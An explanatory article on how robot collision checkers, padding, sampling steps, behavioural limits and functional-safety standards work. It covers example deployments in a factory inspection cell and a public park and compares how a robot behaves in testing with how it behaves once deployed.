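# Collision checking and the behavioural safety of autonomous robots outside the test site

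## What a collision check does and where it sits in a robot

An autonomous robot moves without a person steering each movement, so it needs another way to avoid hitting people, objects and its own parts. Much of this protection comes from a collision checker, software that determines whether an intended position or motion would make the robot touch itself or an obstacle. Factory arms, warehouse robots and driverless cars all use some version of it. Engineers also set explicit limits, called behavioural constraints, on the robot's speed, its distance from people, its contact force and where it may go.

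When a robot arm has to carry a camera from one side of a workpiece to the other, software first uses sensor data or a stored drawing of the surroundings to build an obstacle model, a description of what occupies the space around the robot. A motion planner then proposes a path, and the collision checker tests it against the model. If the path fails, the planner proposes another. Once a path passes, a controller drives the motors along it, while separate devices can halt the arm if necessary. The cycle then repeats with fresh sensor data. Shah and Aamodt, in *Collision Prediction for Robotics Accelerators*, describe this sequence as a pipeline of perception, motion planning and control, and note that the planner typically treats obstacles as fixed within a single run. This matters for safety because if a person steps forward just after the sensors take their reading, the model will not include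 that step until the next run.

### Configuration, free space and clearance

A flat arm with two joints is enough to explain the vocabulary. *Probabilistically Safe Corridors to Guide Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Huh, Arslan and Lee, 2019) uses one with an inner link 0.4 units long and an outer link 1.6 units long. The shoulder angle *a* and the elbow angle *b* determine where every part of the arm is, and together they are called its configuration. With the shoulder at the origin, the elbow is at (0.4 cos *a*, 0.4 sin *a*), and the tip is offset from the elbow by (1.6 cos(*a*+*b*), 1.6 sin(*a*+*b*)). Engineers call this calculation of positions from joint angles forward kinematics.

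Suppose there is a round post of radius 0.1 at the point (1.0, 0.7), and the links are thin lines. At *a* = 90° and *b* = −90°, the outer link lies level at height 0.4 and passes under the post. The clearance, which is the shortest distance between arm and post, is 0.2. If the shoulder turns to 120°, the outer link passes above the post with a clearance of about 0.19. Both configurations are free. At 105°, halfway between them, the outer link runs through the post. A checker that tested only the two ends would report the motion as free, and the arm would hit the post.

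All the possible pairs of angles make up the configuration space, C. The pairs at which the arm touches something form the collision space, O, and the rest form the free space, F = C \ O. Planning a motion means finding an unbroken curve through F from the start to the goal. Someone could draw F on paper for two joints, but not for the six or seven joints of an ordinary industrial or research arm, and *Multi-Robot Motions in Milliseconds* (2026) calls an explicit representation intractable in the general case. Testing one configuration is easy by comparison, since it only requires computing where the links are and checking whether they overlap an obstacle.

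### Why the planner calls the checker thousands of times

Most planners for arms exploit that difference. A sampling-based planner picks configurations at random, keeps the free ones, and tries to join neighbours by short motions until a chain links start and goal. Each motion needs its own test, commonly at a series of intermediate configurations, so planning takes many collision checks. Huh and colleagues counted them for a planar arm with two joints. A roadmap (a network of free configurations and the motions that join them) with 100 points took 7,983 checks and was still disconnected. The first connected roadmap had 300 points and took 81,274 checks and 23 seconds, or a little under 0.3 milliseconds per check.

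According to Shah and Aamodt, collision checking can take more than 90% of a planner's running time. They profiled 1,000 planning problems across several planners and robots and found that between 52% and 93% of the motions checked were in collision. Much of a checker's work is therefore rejecting motions that the robot never makes.

All these calls take time, which explains why so much research goes into speed. *Learning-Accelerated Narrow-Phase Collision Detection via Check Ordering for Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) points out that faster checks let a planner try more samples in the same time. They also leave less time for the obstacle model to go out of date. *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) compared MoveIt, a widely used planning package, with a planner that tests several configurations in one processor instruction.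 For a seven-joint arm, the median planning time was about 17 milliseconds with MoveIt and 0.04 with the faster planner. The slowest runs matter more for safety. On the eight-joint Fetch robot, one MoveIt run in twenty took longer than 3.1 seconds, enough time for a person walking at one metre per second to cover three metres. The corresponding figure for the faster planner was 25 milliseconds, or two and a half centimetres of walking. *VAMP-MR* (2026) has since extended the method to several arms working together, and reports that it validates motions up to 148 times faster than FCL, MoveIt's default collision checker. These gains in speed don't make the checks more accurate, and a fast checker can still give wrong answers if its obstacle model is wrong.

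### Two ways to be wrong

A missed collision occurs when the checker reports a motion as free although the robot would hit something, as in the example of the arm and the post above. A false alarm occurs when the checker rejects a motion that would have been free. Terms for these errors vary between papers, which can confuse readers. *Efficient Path Planning In Manipulation Planning Problems by Actively Reusing Validation Effort* (2023) uses "false positive" for an invalid motion that passes as valid, which is a missed collision. Its experimenters chose how finely to test each motion so that this happened less than once in a thousand motions. That may be a sensible setting for comparing planners, and it shows that people can choose what rate of missed collisions to tolerate. Because the rate applies to each motion, a path made of many motions has many chances to contain an error.

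False alarms come largely from cautious design. Checkers usually replace the robot's true shape with simple volumes that enclose it, such as boxes or spheres (*VAMP-MR* uses 59 spheres for each seven-joint arm), and do the same for obstacles. These volumes are bigger than what they enclose, so the checker rejects some gaps the robot would fit through. Designers can enlarge the volumes to guard against missed collisions, but the robot then takes longer detours, and in a tight space it may find no path at all.

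### Three kinds of safeguard

The planner's collision check is ordinary software, and usually nobody has assessed how often it fails. It runs on a general-purpose computer alongside the robot's other software. It acts before the motion starts, and it can find a way round an obstacle as well as reject a path.

A safety filter works later, while the robot is running. It changes or replaces commands that would break a constraint, for example by slowing a mobile robot that is approaching a wall too fast. If it uses the same sensors and obstacle model as the planner, it is subject to the same errors.

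Unlike a planner, a safety-rated stop cuts the robot's motion without working out a better one. The trigger may be a laser scanner that watches a zone on the floor, a bumper that closes a switch, or an emergency-stop button. "Safety-rated" means that the device was designed and assessed to a standard that limits how often it may fail dangerously. *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, part of the manual for Universal Robots' arms, puts each safety function at Performance Level d, the second highest of five reliability grades, with a category 3 architecture. Category 3 means that no single fault in the safety-related parts may lead to the loss of the safety function (Texas Instruments, 2022). A planner that runs on one computer, with one camera and one obstacle model, offers no comparable guarantee.

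The rating does not cover how a buyer sets the device up. Universal Robots warns that safety settings that differ from those the risk assessment called for can leave hazards in place. It also warns that the assessment has to allow for stopping time, because the arm keeps moving briefly after the stop triggers. An emergency-stop button needs a person to press it, and a scanner protects only the zone it covers.

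### An inspection cell with layered safeguards

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes an installation that combines several of these safeguards. At the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey, a Universal Robots UR10e arm moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of cooker hoods to look for defects. It works close to a human operator, without a full safety enclosure. A neural network tracks the hoods on the conveyor, and the inspection begins when a hood has stood still in front of the arm for more than three seconds. The output of a learned model therefore helps determine when the arm moves.

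MoveIt 2 plans the motions and checks them against a model of the cell's geometry. If an obstacle lies in the planned path, the planner finds another path or reduces the speed. To guard against contact with the operator, the team relies on marked zones for human and robot, compulsory training, and speed limits that follow ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people. At a lower level, an industrial controller runs an emergency-stop circuit that is separate from the planning software and halts all motion. The nearest thing to a safety filter is a monitoring loop that flags uncertain outputs of the vision model before they become robot commands. But the loop checks the confidence of a prediction, and a confident prediction can still lead to an unsafe motion.

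The arrangement makes sense because the layers fail for different reasons. The planner's check will miss an object that isn't in the cell model, but the omission doesn't affect the emergency-stop circuit. Ünal and colleagues report that checking one product now takes 61 seconds instead of 82 and that the station needs one operator instead of three. The paper is good evidence of how a factory arranges its safeguards, but it is weak evidence of how much risk they remove because it gives no counts of collisions, protective stops or near misses.

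### A model compared with a model

A collision checker compares a model of the robot with a model of its surroundings. A result of "free" supports the conclusion that the real arm will not collide only if several conditions hold. The shapes in the robot model must enclose the real robot, including its tool and whatever it carries. The obstacle model must enclose everything solid within the robot's reach until the motion ends. The checker must sample configurations close enough together that it doesn't miss a collision between them, and the motors must keep the arm close enough to the planned path to stay within its clearance from obstacles.

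The obstacle model is often the weakest part of a collision check. Simulation can show how weak, because a simulator has both the true obstacle positions and the noisy ones the robot receives. *ColNav* (2026) measures clearance as the true distance between the bodies at their closest approach, whereas a robot at work has only the distance to the nearest modelled obstacle. In a scenario with manoeuvring obstacles and two settings of sensor noise, the best of the existing checkers compared brought the robot to its goal without a collision in 65% of trials under one setting and 30% under the other. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and some failures may have been robots that never reached the goal rather than collisions, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance alone.

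### Tested and deployed behaviour

A robot's tested behaviour is what it did in the simulated or physical trials its makers ran before release. Its deployed behaviour is what it does after release, where people use it. The gap between the two is the difference in how often and how badly the robot breaks its behavioural constraints.

The driving industry has the most developed terms for the conditions a system is designed for and those it may meet in use. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to function. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard for specifying one, includes both static and dynamic conditions. A published entry for *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and on well-maintained roads. BSI (2023), the British standards body,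 also describes a target operational domain, the real conditions a vehicle may meet where it is deployed, and notes that these may lie outside the design domain. Industrial arms have a rough counterpart in the risk assessment that each installation requires.

A robot can therefore surprise its makers when it meets conditions outside its design domain, or conditions inside the domain that no trial included. A written domain helps in the first case if something detects when the robot crosses the boundary. It helps little in the second, because a phrase such as "fair weather" or "a kitchen-appliance line" covers far more situations than anyone can try.

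The Silverline cell shows that the causes can be ordinary. One is new objects. On white hoods, the vision model mistook the backlit button icons for defects, and accuracy settled at about 85%. An operator only had to take a second look, but a mobile robot that misreads an unfamiliar object may drive into it. Another cause is a change in the people near the robot, because training protects the operators who received it but not a visitor or a night-shift cleaner. The robot itself also changed during installation, when the team fitted extra lamps to the end of the arm and moved the camera platform. Until somebody updates the planner's model, the arm with its extra lamps takes up more space than the model shows.

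The least visible change was in the software. The cell has a second arm, a Comau Racer-5, and the programs for both arms published their joint positions and commands under the same names on the shared network. With both running, neither arm worked reliably until the engineers gave each its own set of names. Testing either arm alone would not have revealed the fault. Ünal and colleagues report no collision from it, but a planner uses those joint positions to locate its own arm. If it received the other arm's positions, it would check a motion from the wrong starting configuration.

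## Stating what the robot must not do

An instruction such as "be careful around children" gives a robot nothing to measure. To turn it into a behavioural constraint, engineers start from a hazard (a possible source of harm) and work out whom it could hurt and how. They then pick a quantity that the robot can measure, set a threshold for it, and decide what the robot does when it reaches the threshold. For example, "keep a safe distance from people" needs a threshold, such as half a metre. A robot whose only sensor is a bumper can't apply that threshold, because a bumper detects people only on contact.

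### A litter-picking robot in a park

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-year evaluation of three service robots. One, made by Angsa, is about waist-high and drives over lawns, finding and sucking up cigarette butts and bottle caps. Its target speed in autonomous mode is 0.3 metres per second. It has a bumper and a camera that records colour and depth, but only the bumper is part of a safety function. A safety function combines a sensor, the logic that reads it and the control that acts on the machine to protect people from a hazard.

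The panel considered who uses a park. A five-year-old may stand in the robot's way or squat in front of it. Someone walking with a hiking pole may fall if the robot ignores the pole. The robot may push over a charcoal grill and scatter embers, burning people it never touches. It may also suck up somebody's medical supplies, which is plausible because the automatic count from a run in Munich counted rotten leaves as cigarette butts. Panel members also saw the robot make sudden turns that forced people nearby to step quickly out of its way.

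Limits for such a robot might look like this. The speed of 0.3 metres per second comes from the trial, and the other thresholds are illustrative.

| Harm | Quantity | Limit | Means of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives into a person or knocks away a pole | Clearance to the nearest person or upright object | At least 0.5 m while moving | Camera |
| The camera misses someone and the robot hits them | Forward speed | At most 0.3 m/s | Wheel sensors |
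| A corner of the robot strikes someone as it turns | Turning rate times distance from pivot to corner | At most 0.3 m/s | Wheel sensors |
| The bumper bruises or crushes | Peak contact force | At most 130 newtons | Test rig, before release |
| The robot tips a grill | Clearance to the nearest grill | At least 1 m | Camera and software that recognises grills |
| The robot strays onto a cycle path | Distance inside the edge of the mapped lawn | At least 0.3 m | Positioning system |

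Turning has its own row because a robot that spins on the spot has a forward speed of zero. If its corner is 0.6 metres from the pivot, the limit allows 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second, and a full turn takes nearly 13 seconds. The area limit needs a margin because the positioning system has error. The robot cannot measure contact force in advance, so its makers measure it on a rig and enforce the force limit through the speed limit.

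Let *x* be the state of the robot and its surroundings, including positions and speeds. Each row gives a function *g*(*x*) that is zero or positive when the robot respects the limit. For clearance to people, the function is *g*₁(*x*) = *d*(*x*) − 0.5, where *d* is the clearance in metres. For forward speed *v*, it is *g*₂(*x*) = 0.3 − |*v*|. The safe set *S* contains the states in which every *g* is at least zero. An ordinary collision checker tests a narrower version of this, in which the state is just a configuration and the only limit is that the robot must not touch an obstacle.

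Each limit makes the robot less useful. In one Munich run the robot missed 7 of the 23 pieces of litter that the panel had laid out, mostly because it steered around people and never reached the ground near them. With a wider clearance around people, it would miss more litter.

### Forbidding contact or limiting its force

Designers can forbid contact with people altogether, or permit it as long as the force is too low to injure. Memmesheimer and colleagues' robots illustrate both choices. A sweeping robot in a pedestrian underpass in Ulm carries a certified laser scanner and stops before it reaches a person. The park robot's certified protection begins only when its bumper touches somebody, a difference partly due to the sweeping robot's size and weight. The park robot's camera usually steers it away earlier, but the camera isn't safety-rated. Its makers may intend to avoid all contact,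 but the only protection with an assessed reliability allows it.

If a robot is banned from touching people, its designer doesn't need to find out how much force a body can bear. But the robot must reliably detect people from far enough away to stop, and that distance grows with speed. In a dense crowd, a robot with this rule may hardly move, and it could never hand anyone a tool. A limit on contact force still protects people when detection fails, but only if the robot is light, slow or soft enough, and the designer has to know which part of the body it will hit.

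ISO/TS 15066, which the Silverline team followed for its speed limits, limits force by body region. For the lower leg, it allows 130 newtons of sustained force, roughly the weight of 13 kilograms, and twice that in a brief impact. It also limits pressure, because the same force does more damage through a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 200 through a metal corner of half a square centimetre.

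A force limit can be converted into a speed limit. Suppose a robot of mass *m* hits a braced leg at speed *v* and its motors cut out on contact. The bumper and the flesh together act like a spring of stiffness *k*, which absorbs the robot's energy of motion, so ½*mv*² = ½*kx*², where *x* is the compression. The peak force is *kx*, which works out as

*F* = *v*√(*mk*).

For an imaginary robot with a mass of 30 kilograms and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak force at 0.3 metres per second is about 164 newtons. That is below the limit of 260 newtons for a brief impact on an adult's leg, which this robot would reach at 0.47 metres per second. It is above the 130 newtons in the table, which is a guess at what might suit a child. To meet that lower limit, the designer would have to slow the robot to 0.24 metres per second or make the bumper more than a third less stiff.

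Force rises in proportion to speed, so the limit has to hold in every mode of operation. The park robot ran faster under remote control, and Memmesheimer and colleagues found that it then exceeded the acceptable impact force.

### How reliable a safeguard has to be

A threshold protects people only if the device that enforces it works. The performance levels of ISO 13849-1 run from a to e and depend on how often a safety function fails dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed. At level a, the probability of a dangerous failure can be as high as one in ten thousand per hour. At level d, which Universal Robots claims for its arms, it is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. If a city ran 500 robots for 2,000 hours a year each, at the upper limit of level d, it should expect about one dangerous failure a year. The failure would hurt someone only if a person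 were in the robot's path at the time.

Designers choose the level they need by judging how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people face the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. In the standard's risk graph, a serious injury with frequent exposure calls for level d if the person can get out of the way, as an adult who knows the robot might, and level e if the person hardly can, as with a small child. If the robot is so slow and soft that it can cause only slight injury, level c is enough even for the child, so reducing the speed lowers the reliability required of the electronics.

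A high grade doesn't make up for a badly chosen threshold, just as it doesn't make up for wrong settings on a Universal Robots arm. It is also weak evidence that a working sensor can detect a thin chrome grill leg.

### The trained, healthy adult

Many existing limits and tests come from factories. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that the industrial standards they drew on apply to healthy working adults who have been introduced to the risks of their workplace. They also cover harm to a single person but not to groups.

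This assumption affects nearly every row of the table. A sensor test based on an adult's leg may not show whether the robot detects a squatting child. A bumper that hits an adult's shin may hit that child's chest or face. An instructed worker knows what the flashing light means and where the emergency stop is, and can step back, while a toddler may walk towards the robot because it looks interesting. An elderly person may see the danger and still be too slow to avoid it. An abrupt stop can also be the wrong response, since a worker expects it but someone else walking close behind may trip.

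Part 2 of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robot applications, explicitly excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). Problems arise when a manufacturer applies a factory limit to a robot used in a park without checking what the limit was based on.

### Which standard would cover the park robot?

ISO 10218 has two parts, one for the robot as sold and one for the complete installation, including the tool, the workpieces and the surrounding cell. The 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066 and, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, requires more than 20 safety functions where the 2011 edition required only a few. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the revision also divides robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements and adds a test of the maximum force that a Class I arm can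 exert. ISO 10218 is the right standard for an inspection arm like Silverline's. It does not cover service robots, consumer products, the hazards of driving an arm on a mobile platform, or the hazards of inherently dangerous loads such as acid or molten metal, so a wheeled arm in a chemical plant would need further standards.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in warehouses and includes tests of whether the truck detects a standing or lying person, but a park robot isn't an industrial truck. IEC 63327 is closer, since it covers commercial cleaning machines and describes them as working among large crowds. The panel used it as the core standard for the sweeper in the underpass. It is written for machines that treat floors, so it doesn't fit a litter picker on grass well.

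The remaining standard is ISO 13482. Its current edition (ISO, 2014) is for personal care robots, in particular servant robots, physical assistants and machines that carry people, all of which differ from a litter picker. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) identified gaps in that edition and called for a new standard. A draft revision that was put to a vote, *Robotics* (ISO, 2024), widens the scope to service robots in both personal and commercial use. It has clauses on collisions, physical contact, speed, force, the limits of the robot's operating space and "autonomous decisions and actions", along with an annex on how well safety functions must perform. In June 2026 ISO still listed the final draft as awaiting approval.

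The draft's wider scope still excludes cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards, driverless industrial trucks and anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour, and the draft has no requirements for robots in road traffic. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports a further objection from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, who argues that the update sets no limits, test methods or enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together. The draft does contain clauses on verification and an example method for evaluating braking distance, so his objection is best read as being about collaboration in particular. It is still serious, because a manufacturer who has identified a hazard also needs a numerical limit to design to.

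Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that in Germany no safety standard applies to everyday encounters between robots and the public. The panel therefore combined pieces of several standards and made its own test objects. Standards for household robots and walking robots are also unfinished. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) appears to be a draft for comment. Robots that balance on legs pose a special difficulty because they can fall over when a protective stop cuts the power. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that an ISO group is writing a standard for them, ISO 25785-1, and hopes to publish it around May 2028.

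The park robot's maker has to meet the EU's essential safety requirements even if no standard fits the robot. The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from January 2027, states these requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards give the technical detail. If a machine conforms to a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Without such a standard, the maker has to argue for its own thresholds.

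### Plastic on the stove

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a large class of hazards would remain even if every limit in the table were right and the robot never broke one. They are concerned with robots that take instructions in ordinary language and do many different jobs, such as cooking, cleaning and repairs. In one of their examples, a robot leaves a piece of plastic on a stove. The robot can carry the plastic slowly, stay well away from everyone and set it down gently on a cold ring, all without breaking a distance, speed or force limit. The fire starts an hour later, when somebody turns the stove on.

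Sinha and colleagues call the avoidance of such outcomes semantic safety, because it depends on what objects are and what people do with them. It also rules out serving peanuts to someone allergic to them or leaving a blanket on a space heater. They contrast it with physical safety, which covers collisions, falls, dropped objects and excessive force. The two differ by degree in how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to appear. A collision does immediate harm and can be detected from the geometry of the scene. A plastic tub left on a stove causes a fire only later, and geometrically it looks the same as a tub on a table.

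The paper sets out a position and a research agenda, and it has no data on how often robots cause this kind of harm. The park robot, a more ordinary machine, lends it some support. A robot that only collects litter can cause hazards of context, such as embers from a toppled grill and missing medical supplies.

There is a strong case for physical limits, which Sinha and colleagues also emphasise. Physical safety can be defined compactly as staying out of an unsafe set of physical states, which is everything outside *S*. Given such a set, engineers can compute whether a planned motion enters it, design controllers that keep out of it, and sometimes prove that a controller will do so for every state in a defined range. These methods have worked on cars, drones and legged robots. The proofs depend on a model, as collision checks do, but a proof with known assumptions is much more useful than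 a general instruction to use common sense. Nobody can write down all the states in which a kitchen is "safe", so no comparable proof is possible there.

The two approaches can be combined, because someone who has thought of a particular hazard can write a constraint for it. For the stove, the constraint could be that no plastic object may rest within ten centimetres of a ring. This has a quantity and a threshold like any other limit, and the grill row in the table works the same way. However, the robot then has to recognise plastic and stoves, so any assurance is only as good as its recognition software. The list of hazards also has no natural end. It would have to include tea towels, wooden boards and unattended oil, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to enumerate them all. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far the geometric method can be extended. It would become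 a real conflict if a manufacturer presented proof of collision avoidance as proof that its robot is safe in a home.

The conflict is sharper when context and geometry call for opposite actions. A robot might be standing in the only doorway of a burning room as people crowd towards it. Its clearance limit requires it to stay still, while anyone watching would want it to move. Designers could let software that interprets the scene override the limit, but a misreading could then send the robot into a crowd when there is no fire. The cautious design lets that software add restrictions and never remove them. If *M* is the set of states the software classifies as acceptable, the robot must stay in the overlap of *S* and *M*. Because the overlap lies inside *S*, a controller that keeps the robot there also respects every physical limit. However, the overlap may be too small to allow any useful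 action, and in the burning room the robot would keep blocking the door. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether physical and semantic safety will need separate techniques or one set of methods can handle both.

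## Checking a pose and the motion between poses

A collision checker tests single configurations, which many papers call poses, and the motions between them. Barring a computer fault, a pose check is wrong only if the shapes it compares are wrong. A motion check can also miss a collision between poses, because it usually tests only a limited number of them along the way.

### From joint angles to an answer

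Suppose a planner proposes a pose for a seven-joint arm reaching across a table for a mug. The checker first uses forward kinematics to calculate where each link would be. In the usual method, which Shah and Aamodt describe, a 4 × 4 matrix holds the rotation and position of a link. The checker multiplies the matrices from the base outwards to find each link's place in the room, then moves the boxes or spheres that represent the link to that place.

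Most obstacles are far from most links, so the checker next discards the distant pairs with a quick test. It encloses each body in a bounding volume, such as a sphere. If the forearm fits into a sphere of radius 0.25 m, the mug fits into one of radius 0.08 m and the centres are 0.6 m apart, the two bodies are at least 0.27 m apart and need no further test. For a large scene, the checker arranges the volumes in a tree, with one box around everything on the table and smaller boxes inside it. If the forearm misses the large box, the checker can skip everything inside it after a single comparison. These shortcuts cause no missed collisions as long as each volume fully encloses its contents.

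Engineers call this stage the broad phase, and the exact test of the remaining pairs the narrow phase. A common narrow-phase method is GJK, named after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi. It works on convex shapes, which have no dents, so engineers must first divide a mug with a handle into several convex pieces. GJK works with the set of differences *a* − *b*, where *a* is any point of one shape and *b* is any point of the other. If the shapes overlap, they share a point, so one of the differences is zero. Otherwise, the length of the shortest difference is the distance between the shapes.

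For example, one flat box covers *x* from 0 to 2, another covers *x* from 5 to 6, and both cover *y* from 0 to 1. Subtracting every point in the second box from every point in the first gives a rectangle that runs from −6 to −3 in *x* and from −1 to 1 in *y*. The point of the rectangle nearest the origin is (−3, 0), so the gap between the boxes is 3.

GJK gets this answer without building the whole set of differences. It starts from any difference and finds the one furthest in the direction of the origin, which requires only the extreme point of each shape along that direction. In three dimensions, it keeps up to four of these differences, which form a tetrahedron, then finds the point in the tetrahedron closest to the origin and searches again from there. If the tetrahedron encloses the origin, the shapes overlap. If no new difference brings the tetrahedron closer to the origin, the shapes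 are apart and the algorithm returns their clearance.

Boxes allow a more direct test, which *RoboGPU* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses in a design for a robotics processor. If two boxes are apart, their projections don't overlap in at least one of 15 directions. A full test takes 30 projections and 15 comparisons, but the checker can stop as soon as it finds a gap. Liu and colleagues report that stopping early saves an average of 65% of the computing time per query.

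A third method replaces the exact test with a lookup. The checker prepares a grid that stores the signed distance from each point to the nearest obstacle surface, which is negative inside an obstacle. A robot sphere of radius *r* is free if the stored distance at its centre is greater than *r*, and the difference is its clearance. Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026) tested such lookups in *cuRoboV2*, a planner that runs on a graphics processor. Using them instead of calculating the distance to each obstacle separately cut the mean planning time from 47 to 38 milliseconds and lowered the success rate by only 0.12 percentage points.

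An arm can also hit itself, so the checker compares its links with one another. It skips neighbouring links because they always touch at their joint. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Sundaralingam and colleagues count 818 pairs for a seven-joint arm and about 162,000 for a humanoid with 48 joints. When several arms share a workspace, the checker must also compare each arm with all the others.

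### Padding and sphere models

A real arm does not follow its planned path exactly, and the camera that located the mug has errors too. Engineers allow for this by padding the robot model, or enlarging it by a margin in every direction. If the arm can stray 5 mm from its path and the obstacle positions are uncertain by 10 mm, the padding has to be at least 15 mm. A gripper 100 mm wide then needs a gap of at least 130 mm.

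Sphere models unavoidably add some padding. Suppose a designer covers a cylindrical link of radius 50 mm with spheres whose centres are 60 mm apart. To cover the surface halfway between two centres, each sphere has to reach 30 mm along the cylinder and 50 mm out from its axis. Its radius must be √(30² + 50²), or about 58 mm, so the spheres extend up to about 8 mm beyond the link. Placing the centres 20 mm apart reduces this padding to about 1 mm but requires about three times as many spheres.

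If the designer instead gave the widely spaced spheres a radius of 50 mm, the model would fit the link closely at its widest points but leave notches 10 mm deep between them. The real link sticks out in these notches, and the checker would miss a collision with an obstacle there, so a model that looks tidier can be less safe. Speed comparisons do not expose this error. *VAMP-MR* gave its own checker and FCL the same spheres, which makes the timing fair, but a gap in the spheres would affect both checkers equally. Thomason and colleagues generated the sphere models for two of their three robots automatically and then tuned them by hand, so their quality depends partly on human care.

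Spheres also make a quick first test. Thomason and colleagues begin with a single large sphere around each link. The checker tests the smaller spheres inside it against an obstacle only if the large sphere collides with that obstacle.

### Permitted contacts and carried objects

A robot has to touch an object to pick it up, so *VAMP-MR* takes a list of permitted contacts, such as the gripper and the object it is about to grasp, and does not check those pairs for collisions. This permits deep overlaps as well as gentle touches. With the gripper and a mug on the list, the checker would pass a motion that drove the gripper straight through the mug. The software should therefore add the pair just before the grasp and remove it as soon as the gripper has let go and backed away.

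Once the gripper closes on the mug, the software has to remove the mug from the obstacle model and attach it to the robot model so that it moves with the hand. In a long task this happens many times. *VAMP-MR* cites assembly tasks in which two arms build with LEGO bricks. The planner plans hundreds of motions in sequence, and the objects in the grippers and the bricks already in place change between motions.

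If the software misses one of these updates, the checker uses a model that doesn't match the robot. Suppose a technician replaces a 100 mm gripper with a 250 mm screwdriver and forgets to change the model. The checker could then report a clearance of 100 mm above a tray for a pose in which the blade would be 50 mm inside it. Ordinary padding is far too small to cover the 150 mm difference. The lamps added to the Silverline arm are an everyday example of the same problem. The opposite mistake, leaving an object in the model after the robot has put it down, mostly causes false alarms because the checker treats the arm as bigger than it is.

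A carried object can also shift. *VAMP-MR* models attachments as rigidly held, as checkers commonly do. If a rod 0.3 m long tilts by 10 degrees in the fingers, its far end moves 52 mm from its modelled position. A gripper that measures how far its fingers have closed can detect that the rod has fallen out, but it may not detect the tilt.

A collision-free motion can also fail because the load is too heavy for the motors. Sundaralingam and colleagues planned motions for a seven-joint arm in 2,600 cluttered scenes and checked whether the motors could carry them out with a 3 kg load. cuRobo, the predecessor of their system, found a collision-free motion within its speed and acceleration limits in 99.8% of the scenes, but only 77.1% of its results also stayed within the torque limits. The figure was between 72% and 75% for the sampling-based planners in the comparison. Their system, cuRoboV2,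 includes torque limits in its planning and reached 99.7%. An arm that can't produce the required torque will lag behind its plan or leave the path, and the collision check covered only the planned path.

### How an arm can jump a rod

The checker also has to test the motion from one pose to the next, which it usually does by testing poses at steps along the way. For example, an arm might reach 0.8 m from its shoulder and have a tip 20 mm wide, with an upright rod 10 mm thick in its way. If the shoulder turns 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) between tested poses, the tip moves 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 m, or 40 mm. Measured along its path, the tip covers 0 to 20 mm in one tested pose and 40 to 60 mm in the next. If the rod occupies 25 to 35 mm, both poses clear it by 5 mm, so the checker reports the motion as free even though the real arm will hit the rod.

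For this tip and rod, a checker using any step shorter than 30 mm would find the collision, but calculating that limit requires knowing the rod's thickness. Vatcha and Xiao (2009), in *Perceiving Guaranteed Continuously Collision-free Robot Trajectories in an Unknown and Unpredictable Environment*, point out that checkers are especially likely to miss collisions when the size of the obstacles isn't known beforehand, and that finer steps take more time without removing the problem. Even when the tested positions overlap, a round tip leaves small unchecked notches along the edges of its path. With a tip 20 mm across and steps of 4 mm, the notches are about 0.2 mm deep. The checker can still miss a graze of that depth, but not a rod in the middle of the path.

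The steps in published benchmarks can be longer than those in the example. *VAMP-MR* tested motions at intervals of 0.1 radians, summed over all the joints. If only the shoulder moved, the tip of the 0.8 m arm would travel 80 mm between tests. That interval is reasonable for comparing speeds, but an engineer who used it in a cell full of thin fixtures would risk missing a collision.

Padding can account for the untested motion between poses. At any moment in the 40 mm step, each point of the arm is within 20 mm of its position at one of the two tested poses. If the model has 20 mm of padding to spare, the padded arm at those poses therefore covers everything the real arm passes through. However, this padding also rules out any planned motion within 20 mm of an object, and so prevents much useful work inside a shelf or a machine.

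### When two clear poses prove the motion between them

A better remedy uses the clearance that GJK or a distance grid already provides. Suppose the obstacles don't move, and let *d*₁ be the robot's clearance at the start of a motion and *d*₂ its clearance at the end. If every point of the robot travels less than *d*₁ + *d*₂, the motion is collision-free. This is because a point that hits an obstacle on the way must travel at least *d*₁ to reach it and at least *d*₂ more to reach its final position.

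Vatcha and Xiao describe a related rule, used in an earlier checking algorithm, that compares the distance two objects travel with the clearance between them at the start of the motion. Using the clearance at both the start and the end lets the checker approve longer motions.

The checker also needs an upper bound on how far any point travels. When one joint turns, this bound is the angle in radians times the distance from the joint's axis to the furthest part of the arm. When several joints turn, the checker can add up these products, using the greatest reach the arm could have beyond each joint. The sum may exceed the true distance, which leads to extra tests but can't cause a missed collision.

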